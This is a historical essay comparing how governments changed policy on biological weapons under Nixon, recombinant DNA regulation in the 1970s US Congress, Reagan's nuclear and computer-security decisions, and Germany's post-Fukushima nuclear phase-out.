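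The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the possession of biological weapons, is a fairer comparison than the protocol, because the protocol affected weapons that soldiers were using, whereas the armed forces had already lost their biological weapons. The convention opened for signature in April 1972, and Nixon sent it to the Senate on 10 August, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). The Senate did not approve either treaty until December 1974. A measure that needed a vote could therefore take more than two years, even when it required the military to give up almost nothing.

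### Toxins, leftovers and the Soviet Union

Nixon's order did not settle whether toxins were covered. Toxins are poisons that living organisms make but that do not themselves multiply, so officials could classify them as either chemical or biological weapons. The Army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin. Kissinger ordered another study on 31 December 1969, and Meselson circulated a paper in January. The chiefs wanted to keep the option of producing toxins by any method, while Laird's department wanted to continue research into making them synthetically. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins however they were made and restricted research to defence. This second decision took about six weeks, as the arguments were already familiar.

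Getting rid of the stocks took longer. Guhin, a member of Kissinger's staff, was still asking for the Pentagon's proposals after the toxin decision, in a memorandum titled *Request for Defense's Recommendations re Destruction of Biological Weapons*. Laird sent his plan in July 1970, with an inventory that included 220 pounds of anthrax. Senate hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had kept a small collection of its own, including 100 grams of anthrax. Laird had also hoped to protect the chemical programme, but Mauroni writes that Congress went on treating the two kinds of weapon together, and that plans to modernise the chemical arsenal suffered badly as a result.

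The American renunciation lasted, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme despite joining the convention. The treaty had no inspection system, a difficulty that the arms control agency's deputy director had raised at the November meeting. The first annual review under Nixon's order also found American intelligence on Soviet and Chinese programmes inadequate. Wampler suggests that the CIA's leftover stocks and the defensive research that Nixon allowed may have helped persuade the Soviets that the Americans had never really stopped.

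This shows that one government's change of mind can do little to bind another, but it doesn't refute the argument the NSC accepted in 1969, that nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary whatever the Soviets did. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

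## Genetic engineering in the US Congress, 1974 to 1979

In the spring of 1977, a federal law on genetic engineering looked very likely. A comment in the Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found near-consensus that some legislation would pass, and treated how strict it would be as the open question. But the Senate shelved its main bill that October, a milder House bill died the following year, and Congress passed no law. By then, some of the biologists who had first raised the alarm were telling Congress that they had overstated it.

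### From a telephone call to Asilomar

Biologists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut genetic material from different organisms and then splicing the pieces together. They can then put it into a bacterium, which copies the new genes as it multiplies and may make a useful product such as insulin.

Scientists usually spliced genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus was known to cause tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the work. In 1973, scientists at a research conference learned how easy splicing had become and asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge of the study.

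His committee published its letter in July 1974. Its main request was that scientists everywhere voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, to write safety guidelines.

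About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should follow the pause. One working group described three dangers. An inserted gene might make a bacterium produce a poison, make it more infectious or able to live in new places, or get into the cells of a plant or animal and alter them. Nobody could say how likely any of this was, and the experiments that could answer the question were the ones suspected of being dangerous. On the last morning the participants voted to resume most of the work with safeguards, with only four or five against.

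The Asilomar organisers had kept human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Senator Edward Kennedy objected to the whole procedure. *Germ Line Gene Editing*, a law review article, quotes his complaint that the scientists "were making public policy" and making it in private.

### Guidelines with a gap in them

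Donald Fredrickson became director of the NIH a few months after Asilomar and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of containment, from simple laboratories for harmless organisms to sealed ones with airlocks and protective clothing. They also required weakened strains of *E. coli* that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants, and other federal agencies soon agreed to require the scientists they funded to follow them too. A company spending its own money could ignore the guidelines, although most chose to follow them, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982). In July 1976 Kennedy and Jacob Javits, a Republican senator from New York, wrote to President Ford urging him to find ways of applying the guidelines to everyone.

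That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held contentious hearings on the experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. (The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* dates the hearings to 1977, which appears to be a year too late.) The city set up a committee to inspect laboratories and review the containment of every proposed experiment. Other towns and several states also took up the question, and researchers began to fear that the rules would differ from place to place.

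### Why a law looked likely

When a new Congress sat in January 1977, Kennedy had already been voicing concern about genetic engineering in public for nearly two years. When Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat who chaired the House health subcommittee, opened hearings in March, he had seven bills and a resolution to consider. Some bills in that Congress would have halted the research until the government had assessed the risks, and others would have licensed laboratories. In May, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate DNA Bill Draws Vellucci Ire*, a Senate lawyer expected the full committee to recommend a bill within the month.

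Almost everyone involved had a reason to want a law. Critics of the research wanted the guidelines to cover industry. A committee of federal agencies had concluded in March that existing statutes were inadequate. Fields reported later that year, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, that many researchers were also asking for legislation because it could set uniform national rules.

The main bills differed over who would be in charge:

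- Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, would have created a national commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists. One-third of each local safety committee would have been non-biologists with no connection to the institution. The bill left towns and states fairly free to set stricter rules.
- Rogers's bill, H.R. 7897, gave the job to the secretary of health, education and welfare, with broad powers of inspection. A local rule could be stricter than the federal one only if it was necessary to protect health or the environment.

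Neither bill would have changed the safety standards much. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memorandum for Rogers's subcommittee, Zimmerman insists that everyone expected to use the NIH's standards. He was promoting the next bill at the time and had a reason to play down the quarrel, but the bills support his claim. Congress was arguing about who would enforce the rules and whether Cambridge could add to them.

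### How the support fell away

In 1974 Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, answered Berg's letter with a 16-page memorandum that called for tighter restrictions, and promised to stop some of his own experiments. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson with evidence for loosening the rules. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an opinion piece hostile to the bills, reports that 137 participants at that June's Gordon Conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. An earlier meeting in the same series had sent the first warning in 1973.

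Also in June, specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used and that biologists had grown since the 1920s. The meeting led scientists to stop regarding K-12 turning into a dangerous gut infection as a serious hazard. That removed the most frightening possibility for the roughly 80% of experiments that used K-12, but it left open what might happen with other organisms.

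Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that the legislation was advancing just as some of the people who had first raised the alarm were lobbying against it. Scientific societies and universities organised much of this lobbying. Harlyn Halvorson, who led the American Society for Microbiology, became a prominent critic of Kennedy's bill but still favoured a milder law. University administrators pressed for a federal law that would override local rules, while environmental groups lobbied just as hard to preserve them.

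Kennedy's committee sent S. 1217 to the Senate with a report dated 22 July. Histories of the debate say that Kennedy withdrew his support in September and turned to the idea of temporarily extending the guidelines. On 26 October, the Senate moved the bill to the part of its calendar for tabled subjects at the request of Majority Leader Robert Byrd. This was 96 days after the report, slightly longer than the drug bill of 1962 had taken to get from the front page of the Washington Post to the president's desk.

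The House tried again in 1978. Rogers and Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee, backed a two-year measure to apply the guidelines to everyone, with $5,000 fines for violations. Fredrickson called it the most promising solution yet. Universities were involved in the drafting. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Staggers at one point asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a bill, before Rogers persuaded him to accept a different text. Two committees approved the resulting H.R. 11192, but the House never voted on it.

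### Did better evidence lower the concern?

The main reason to believe this is who changed their minds. Curtiss had been among the most cautious people in the field and had given up experiments of his own, so legislators had good reason to listen when he said the danger was smaller than he had feared. The timing also fits, because the letters and the Falmouth meeting came before the Senate bill collapsed. In addition, nobody had reported harm from the experiments already under way.

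Other countries also relaxed their rules at roughly the same time. Britain did so after 1978, even though trade unions representing laboratory staff sat on the government's advisory committee. Lobbying by American universities is very unlikely to have caused that change.

Some of the reassuring evidence was old, which is a difficulty for this account. Two British scientists had presented experiments at Asilomar in 1975 suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its added genes to other gut bacteria, yet the conference still ended with strict rules. Fredrickson attributes this to the conference moving too fast for anyone to digest the calculations, which is plausible given that it lasted three and a half crowded days. But by the time scientists found the argument compelling, Congress was also considering a commission that would have put them in the minority.

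### Or did researchers protect themselves?

The historian Susan Wright takes up this second possibility in *Molecular Politics* (1994), whose chapter on 1977 is titled "Derailing Legislation". In her view, the science remained too uncertain throughout the controversy to dictate any one policy, so she looks at power instead. She argues that Asilomar, by treating the hazards as a technical problem, had made biomedical researchers the natural judges of their own work. Her answer to the point about other countries is that pressure from a new industry and fear of foreign competition then pushed policy in the same direction in both Britain and the United States.

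Money was at stake. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic splicing technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, one of the technique's two inventors, helped found Genentech in 1976. The other, Stanley Cohen, stayed out of Genentech but campaigned against legislation. In *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, written in August 1977, Fornell (1977) preferred the health department to Kennedy's commission, partly because the department would give "the proprietary aspects of our programs" proper treatment. He also offered to help with the lobbying. The letter is unusually frank, but a single letter is little evidence about a whole profession.

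The story fits less well with what researchers did before 1977. They stopped their own experiments in 1974, although they had careers and grants at stake then too. They also did not all oppose a statute. Harvard withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened the language on federal standards, which suggests that it was not simply trying to avoid regulation.

A breach of the guidelines offers a rough test of the two explanations. Between January and March 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the clones after discovering the mistake, and later destroyed them. The story became public that autumn, and in November a Senate subcommittee under Adlai Stevenson III questioned the scientists involved. The breach hurt nobody and provided almost no evidence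 about whether gene splicing was dangerous, but it suggested that competing laboratories might not police themselves well. If the Senate had been mainly interested in self-policing, the breach would have given it a new reason to revive S. 1217, but it did not do so.

The new risk estimates explain the loss of urgency better than the lobbying does. Without them, the lobbyists would have had to ask senators to ignore a possible epidemic. But Kennedy had complained about who was making the decisions, and no finding about K-12 could resolve that. The researchers' influence helps explain why Congress dropped his complaint along with its fear of epidemics. According to Zimmerman, a deluge of amendments on small procedural points also slowed the 1977 bills until they stopped through inertia. Members who were no longer frightened had little reason to work through the amendments, and they could justify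 not doing so by pointing to the existing guidelines.

### Nineteen days of hearings, then one

According to Johnson's list of hearings, four congressional committees held 19 days of hearings on recombinant DNA in 1977, 14 of them before the end of May. She lists only one day in 1978, and the next hearing, in May 1980, was about industrial applications. This steep rise and fall in attention fits the issue-attention cycle, and nearly all of it took place in the first year of a two-year Congress.

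The election of November 1976 had little to do with the rise in concern. Kennedy's subcommittee had already held a hearing in April 1975, and the Ford administration had already issued the guidelines. Members of the new Congress introduced many bills, but no law on the subject passed between 1974 and 1979. If Congress had moved as fast as it did in 1962, it might well have passed one before most members heard that the scientists were having second thoughts.

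The administrative rules changed more slowly in both directions. They arrived almost two years after Berg's letter, and Fredrickson says the Asilomar agreements were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978, about eighteen months after Falmouth. One reason was that the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision. In a foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters writes that members of Congress who seemed ready to create a new regulator may also have slowed the revision. If he is right, the bills helped keep the rules strict even though none passed.

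Kennedy also got a little of what he had wanted in December 1978, when the NIH's advisory committee gained 14 new members, six of them non-biologists, after Joseph Califano, the health secretary, pressed for lay members. Fredrickson had doubts at first but later decided that the change had calmed the politics.

The committee gradually loosened the rules, and in July 1981 the NIH exempted work with K-12 altogether. That year David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, proposed with a colleague that the remaining guidelines become a voluntary code. The committee refused, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The guidelines were still in force decades later, and the National Library of Medicine notes that no one had accidentally created a new epidemic disease in thirty years of research. Fredrickson argues that this record is no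 reason to fault the caution of 1975, because nobody at Asilomar could have known it. For the same reason, the record is not evidence that Congress was wise to drop the subject in 1977.

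## Reagan on nuclear war and computer security, 1981 to 1987

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 as a critic of arms agreements with the Soviet Union and signed one in December 1987. He never announced a change of mind about nuclear war, and historians still disagree about whether his beliefs, his strategy or only the Soviet leadership changed in between. His response to a second danger, hackers breaking into government computers, is easier to trace. It started with a film he watched in June 1983 and led to a binding order 15 months later.

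### An arms build-up and a horror of war

Reagan spent heavily on new bombers and missiles, on the theory that the United States had to be strong before it could negotiate. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and proposed a defence against missiles, which critics nicknamed Star Wars. In November 1981 he had offered to keep new American medium-range missiles out of Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. The Soviet Union refused, as the Nuclear Museum recounts, and American Pershing missiles arrived in Europe by the end of 1983.

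Reagan loathed nuclear weapons even while he was buying them. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, he had worried about them for years and wanted to abolish them. Before he took office, top advisers wondered whether he would order retaliation if warned of a Soviet strike. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

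Officials gave Reagan his first full briefing on the war plans on 26 February 1982, and their outline warned that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans. The following week he visited an exercise in the White House and saw much of the United States turn into "a sea of red". Nobody knows what he made of either. Popular accounts, including The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983*, instead put his first briefing in late 1983, which makes it look like part of a sudden awakening.

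Reagan also faced public pressure from the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The movement brought hundreds of thousands of people to a rally in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983. Reagan opposed a freeze, arguing that it would preserve a Soviet advantage.

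### The autumn of 1983

On 31 August 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace. Six weeks later, at Camp David, Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October calls it "very effective" and says it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. Gizmodo interprets this as Reagan finding his tough policy confirmed. That is partly fair, since he wrote in another *Diary Entry* (1983) two days later that making the Soviets a further offer would be "lousy negotiating strategy".

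In November, NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet military reacted by moving nuclear weapons from storage to forward positions, flying far more reconnaissance missions than usual and suspending air traffic, according to a secret 1990 American report cited in The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021) reports that American signals intelligence also picked up a Soviet air army preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the American general watching this, decided not to raise his own side's alert.

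How close the 1983 exercise came to causing a war is still disputed. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews for its 1990 report, according to a State Department editorial note. The board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger", in a passage quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015). War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) objects that American intelligence conclusions cannot settle what the Soviets thought. It argues that Eastern-bloc archives and interviews with Soviet security leaders do not support the claim that the exercise almost escalated out of control.

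The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, warned of a real risk of war, along with papers showing that senior Soviet military, intelligence and political figures feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". These documents are much stronger evidence that Soviet officials feared an attack than that they nearly launched one. However, what Reagan knew about Soviet fears, and when he knew it, matters more for explaining why American policy changed.

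### A speech, an election and a treaty

On 16 January 1984, Reagan gave a televised address calling for dialogue with the Soviet Union and large cuts in nuclear arsenals. He said deterrence was essential but "not the beginning and end" of his policy. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* traces the address to a meeting of officials on 19 November, after which Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, began a draft. The official Soviet news agency, TASS, called the speech propaganda and saw no sign of positive change.

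In November 1984 Reagan won re-election with 49 of the 50 states. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and in October 1986 the two men met in Reykjavik, where they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on missile defence to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Early in 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for a deal on medium-range missiles. On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

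### Changed belief or changed strategy?

In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Gorbachev cannot have caused the change in American policy toward the Soviet Union, because it began with Reagan's speech in January 1984, almost 14 months before Gorbachev took power. In her account, the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner, the film *The Day After*, a briefing on American nuclear war plans and the NATO exercise Able Archer left Reagan afraid that a war could start by accident or misunderstanding.

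In his published diary for 18 November 1983, after another sobering briefing on the nuclear war plans, Reagan wrote that the Soviets seemed so paranoid about being attacked that the United States ought to tell them, without going soft, that nobody intended to attack. The next day, officials discussed the need for a speech. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan later wondered whether the Soviets "are scared of us & think we are a threat" and wanted to explore this with them face to face.

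Other documents cast doubt on whether Able Archer prompted the speech. Talking points dated 28 March 1984, ten weeks after the speech, have Reagan asking his ambassador in Moscow, Arthur Hartman, whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or were just putting on a show (date from National Security Archive, 2014; question from National Security Archive). The next day, Meyer (1984), in *Memorandum From the Vice Chairman of the National Intelligence Council*, passed on a recommendation to re-examine what the government knew about Soviet reactions to the exercise. Reagan may have suspected in November that the Soviets were afraid, but the intelligence agencies had not established it by January. The National Security Archive (2025) has since republished Able Archer records that the State Department quietly deleted from its official history.

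Historians have offered at least three other explanations for the shift. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), emphasises anti-nuclear convictions that Reagan had held for decades. If he is right, the build-up and the talks were successive stages of one plan. The speech supports this reading, because Reagan said the country was in its strongest position in years to build a working relationship with Moscow. The Office of the Historian also dates Secretary of State George Shultz's "four-part agenda" to the first months of 1983, so officials were already preparing for dialogue before the frightening autumn.

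Reagan gave his peace speech in January 1984, an election year, and some Americans said at the time that they suspected an election strategy. He complained in his diary that evening that the press was explaining the speech as politics. But he pursued the policy for four more years after the November election, when he could have dropped it if he had wanted only votes. The campaign may still have influenced when he spoke and how gently.

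The third explanation is that Gorbachev deserves most of the credit. It explains the treaty much better than the speech. The treaty's main term, no medium-range missiles on either side, was close to what Reagan had offered in 1981, so the Soviets had changed their position more than the Americans had.

Reagan's fear of nuclear war probably did not change, because he had expressed it well before 1983. There is better evidence that he changed his view of the Soviet government, from one that only threatened others to one that might also feel threatened. The new view would have made an accidental war seem more likely and reassurance more useful. It would also have suited a president who now felt strong enough to negotiate, so the speech alone cannot show whether he believed it or was using it as strategy.

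Private writing gives some evidence of a leader's motives, but it is limited. On the night of the speech, Reagan wrote in his diary that he and his staff had carefully crafted it to counter Soviet propaganda that the United States was insincere about wanting peace. He could have written that whether he was sincere or concerned mainly with appearances. What a leader does after an incentive disappears is better evidence, and here it counts against the election theory. But that evidence takes years to emerge, so nobody could have used it in January 1984.

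### From *WarGames* to a presidential order

*WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into an American air-defence computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it the next night. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that Vessey came back a week later and told him "the problem is much worse than you think".

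*WarGames* prompted the president's question, and Vessey could answer it so quickly because specialists inside and outside the government had been worrying for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned about networked computers in April 1967 and later advised the film's writers. Ware's friend Donald Latham, the Pentagon official Vessey asked to look into the question, knew that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems. Other countries could do the same to the United States.

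On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Kaplan presents as the result of the president's question. According to a routing sheet filed with the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a White House official had convened a small group on 29 August 1983, 82 days after Reagan's question, to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. But the sheet does not mention *WarGames*, and the old policy might have been due for revision anyway. The most noticeable change was the addition of computers, which is consistent with Kaplan's account but does not prove it.

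The NSA had prepared the first draft, and the sheet already describes the NSA's proposed role as controversial. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the agency's director "national manager" with power to approve all security standards for government systems. The directive covered sensitive but unclassified information as well as secrets. It had the government encourage, advise and assist private companies, not command them, so Kaplan overstates its reach in writing that it also put the NSA in charge of business and personal computers.

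### Congress gives the job to civilians

Few people in Congress denied the danger. Its auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies in 1985 and found every one vulnerable. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), GAO also welcomed the directive as a positive step. As with Senator Kennedy's genetic engineering bill, the fight was about who should be in charge.

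The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) sets out the objections. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, complained that the NSA had "a tendency to classify everything". Dan Glickman, who chaired the subcommittee on the subject, pointed out that a president could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a regulation a national security directive. Civil liberties advocates and engineers worried that a vague category of "sensitive" information would restrict access to public records and scientific exchange.

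Glickman introduced a bill in June 1985, but it failed in the House at the end of that Congress under a procedure requiring a two-thirds majority. The administration made the quarrel worse in October 1986, when John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), which critics feared would apply to government contractors. Poindexter resigned the next month over the Iran-Contra affair. His successor, Frank Carlucci, negotiated with the House committees and withdrew the policy in March 1987.

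Glickman had introduced a new bill that January, on the first day of the next Congress. The House passed it in June, and it became law on 8 January 1988 as Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988). The Democrats' Senate win in the preceding election explains little of this success, because the earlier bill had failed in the House, which they already controlled. The act made the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, responsible for standards protecting sensitive unclassified information in federal computers. The bureau would use NSA guidelines where it judged them suitable. Agencies had six months to identify their sensitive systems and a year to write security plans.

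The NSA kept some of its influence. In 1989 GAO testified that the bureau, by then renamed, appeared to have signed an agreement giving the NSA more than the advisory role Congress intended.

### Why the treaty took longer

| Entry | Nuclear war | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the term | 20 January 1981 | 20 January 1981 |
| Trigger | Disputed: the events of autumn 1983, or Gorbachev's arrival in March 1985 | Reagan's question after *WarGames*, 8 June 1983 |
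| First stated change | The speech of 16 January 1984 | Vessey's answer, a week after the question |
| First binding act | The treaty of December 1987, in force from June 1988 | NSDD-145, 17 September 1984 |
| Whether it lasted | Until the United States withdrew in 2019 | The concern did; Congress limited the NSA's role in 1988 |

Reagan could start a review by asking a question and bind his own agencies by signing an order, as Nixon had in 1969, but he needed Soviet agreement to eliminate Soviet missiles. He proposed a missile deal in 1981 and softened his tone in 1984, but he got no treaty until a Soviet leader also wanted one. The computer order was easy to attack because its opponents had never had a chance to bargain over it, and they used Congress to get that chance.

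Neither change came soon after an American election. Reagan asked about *WarGames* in the twenty-ninth month of his first term and gave the conciliatory speech just over a year before that term ended. His landslide in November 1984 kept him in office. The leadership change in Moscow four months later made the treaty possible.

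## Germany's reversal on nuclear power, 2009 to 2011

In October 2010 the German parliament extended the working lives of the country's nuclear reactors. In June 2011 the same parliament voted to close them all by 2022. The Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan began between the two votes, on 11 March 2011, and there was no national election in that period. In the American drug case it was hard to find officials who had clearly changed their minds, but in Germany a whole governing majority reversed itself within eight months. Because an election led to the first vote and an accident led to the second, the case also shows how long each took to change the law.

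### An exit that already existed

A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. The deal, which became law in 2002, limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. Under the deal, the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s.

Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU, allied with the Bavarian CSU) and the Free Democrats (FDP) campaigned for longer reactor lifetimes and won the election of 27 September 2009. Their government took office on 28 October 2009, and the Bundestag passed the extension on 28 October 2010. It gave Germany's 17 reactors an average of 12 more years. Seed Daily (2011) describes the extension as unpopular even before the Fukushima accident. Nuclear power supplied 22.4% of German electricity in 2010, according to the French embassy briefing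 *Conséquences de l'accident de Fukushima sur la politique énergétique Allemande* (Guidez and Chezel, 2011).

The extension postponed Germany's nuclear exit without cancelling it, and the government and opposition were arguing about when it should happen. Merkel called nuclear power a bridge to renewable energy, and two days after the accident began she was still saying that Germany had decided to phase out nuclear power.

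### Five days in March

The earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on a Friday. On Saturday Merkel announced a safety review of German plants. The same day, 60,000 people joined a long-planned demonstration against nuclear power in Baden-Württemberg, a state that would hold an election two weeks later.

On Sunday evening, Merkel told the broadcaster ARD (2011) that German plants were safe as far as anyone knew, and that if she thought otherwise, her oath of office would oblige her to shut them at once. She declined to close the oldest ones. Asked whether voters would desert her if she did nothing, she answered that her government did not make policy around every state election.

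On Monday Merkel suspended the extension for three months. She told reporters that events in Japan had shown supposedly impossible risks could not be ruled out entirely. At the same news conference, according to Reuters' *GERMANY* (2011), she said, "We know how safe Germany's nuclear power plants are." Her government also rejected a hasty exit that would leave Germany importing nuclear power.

On Tuesday, after meeting the premiers of the states with reactors, Merkel announced that the seven reactors that had started up before the end of 1980 would go offline for three months (Associated Press, 2011). An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service. She had refused this step less than two days earlier. Since then there had been a second hydrogen explosion in Japan, but nobody had discovered anything new about the German reactors.

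The legal basis was weak. A chancellor cannot suspend a statute by announcement, so the extension remained law until parliament repealed it. The states ordered the shutdowns under a clause of the Atomic Energy Act intended for suspected danger, although Merkel had just said she saw none.

### The state election

The CDU had governed Baden-Württemberg since 1953. On 27 March it won 39% of the vote and its FDP allies 5.3%, according to preliminary results in the BBC's *Germany*. The Greens won 24.2%, about twice their previous share, and the Social Democrats 23.1%. Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state.

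Many newspapers said that Fukushima had made the Green politician Winfried Kretschmann premier of Baden-Württemberg. Gabriel and Kornelius (2011), in *Die baden-württembergische Landtagswahl vom 27. März 2011*, reject any single cause. Most pollsters already had the Greens clearly above 20% before the accident, partly because of a long fight over rebuilding Stuttgart's railway station. But the accident made nuclear power by far the biggest issue of the campaign. It also forced the incumbent CDU premier, Stefan Mappus, to either defy Merkel or reverse his position. He had fought so hard for longer reactor lifetimes that he had called for the federal environment minister's removal, but he now reversed his position.

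The result was close enough that the accident could have decided it. A survey cited by the Polish research institute OSW (2011) estimated that 87,000 former CDU voters and 61,000 former FDP voters switched to the Greens. The governing parties finished about 152,000 votes behind their opponents, so they would have finished ahead if slightly more than half of those voters had stayed. The number who switched because of Fukushima is unknown.

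### What the two commissions found

On 17 March the Federal Environment Ministry asked the Reactor Safety Commission, its standing body of technical advisers, to review all 17 plants in light of the accident. The commission reported on 17 May. The ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants* says that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima, and that the results did not vary consistently with a plant's age, because operators had fitted some old plants with extra emergency systems. The commission warned that it had lacked the time to derive its test criteria scientifically and had mostly had to assume them. Umweltbundesamt's *RSK-Bericht zur Überprüfung der Kernkraftwerke vorgelegt* notes that the 116-page report made no recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest reactors permanently.

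Merkel herself created the second body, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, which worked from 4 April to 28 May. Its 17 members included a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck and a trade union leader. The government asked it to consider the ethical basis for a decision on energy. In late April it questioned about 30 experts on live television in a day-long session. Its report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade and keeping the eight idle reactors shut.

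The members disagreed about how to judge a catastrophe. Some rejected nuclear power categorically, arguing that the damage from the worst accident has no limit in space or time and so can't be weighed against anything. Others wanted to compare the risks of every energy source, including the likelihood of accidents. Both groups could support the exit because they agreed that Germany had less risky ways to produce electricity. In countries without such alternatives, the second group's reasoning could justify keeping the reactors.

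The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply also wrote that Fukushima had changed how people saw the dangers of nuclear power, but not the dangers themselves. If so, the case for phasing out nuclear power was just as strong in October 2010, when parliament voted to extend the reactors' operating lives.

The dates suggest that this advice mostly justified a decision already taken. On 15 April, eleven days after the Ethics Commission started work, Merkel met the state premiers and said afterwards that everyone wanted to leave nuclear power as soon as possible. A draft of the commission's report naming 2021 as the exit year had leaked by 11 May, according to DW's *End to nuclear energy* (2011), so the commission had reached its main conclusion before the safety experts published theirs. On 27 May, three days before the ethics report came out, all 16 state environment ministers asked for the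 seven oldest plants to stay closed.

The advice had little effect on the details either. The commission hoped annual reviews might bring the closures forward, and proposed an independent parliamentary representative to oversee them. Merkel accepted annual reviews but said the exit dates were fixed and the government would conduct the reviews. The commission was more useful for giving former supporters of nuclear power a respectable reason to vote to phase it out.

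### The vote

The cabinet approved the bill on 6 June. The Bundestag passed it on 30 June, 111 days after the accident, by 513 votes to 79 with 8 abstentions. The Bundestag's official roll call, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011), shows that 70 of the 79 opponents belonged to the Left party, which wanted a faster exit. In the governing parties, 313 members voted yes and seven voted no.

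The law took effect on 6 August and ended the operating rights of the eight idle reactors. The other nine were to close between 2015 and the end of 2022. By comparison, the extension had come 13 months after the 2009 election, and it had been in force for only three months when Merkel suspended it.

### Merkel's explanation

Merkel had long supported nuclear power before she turned against it. When she became environment minister in 1994, she said that people were demonising nuclear energy, according to the political monthly Blätter. In a video podcast on 16 April 2011, she said she had always supported it but had now seen safety planning fail in a highly developed industrial country.

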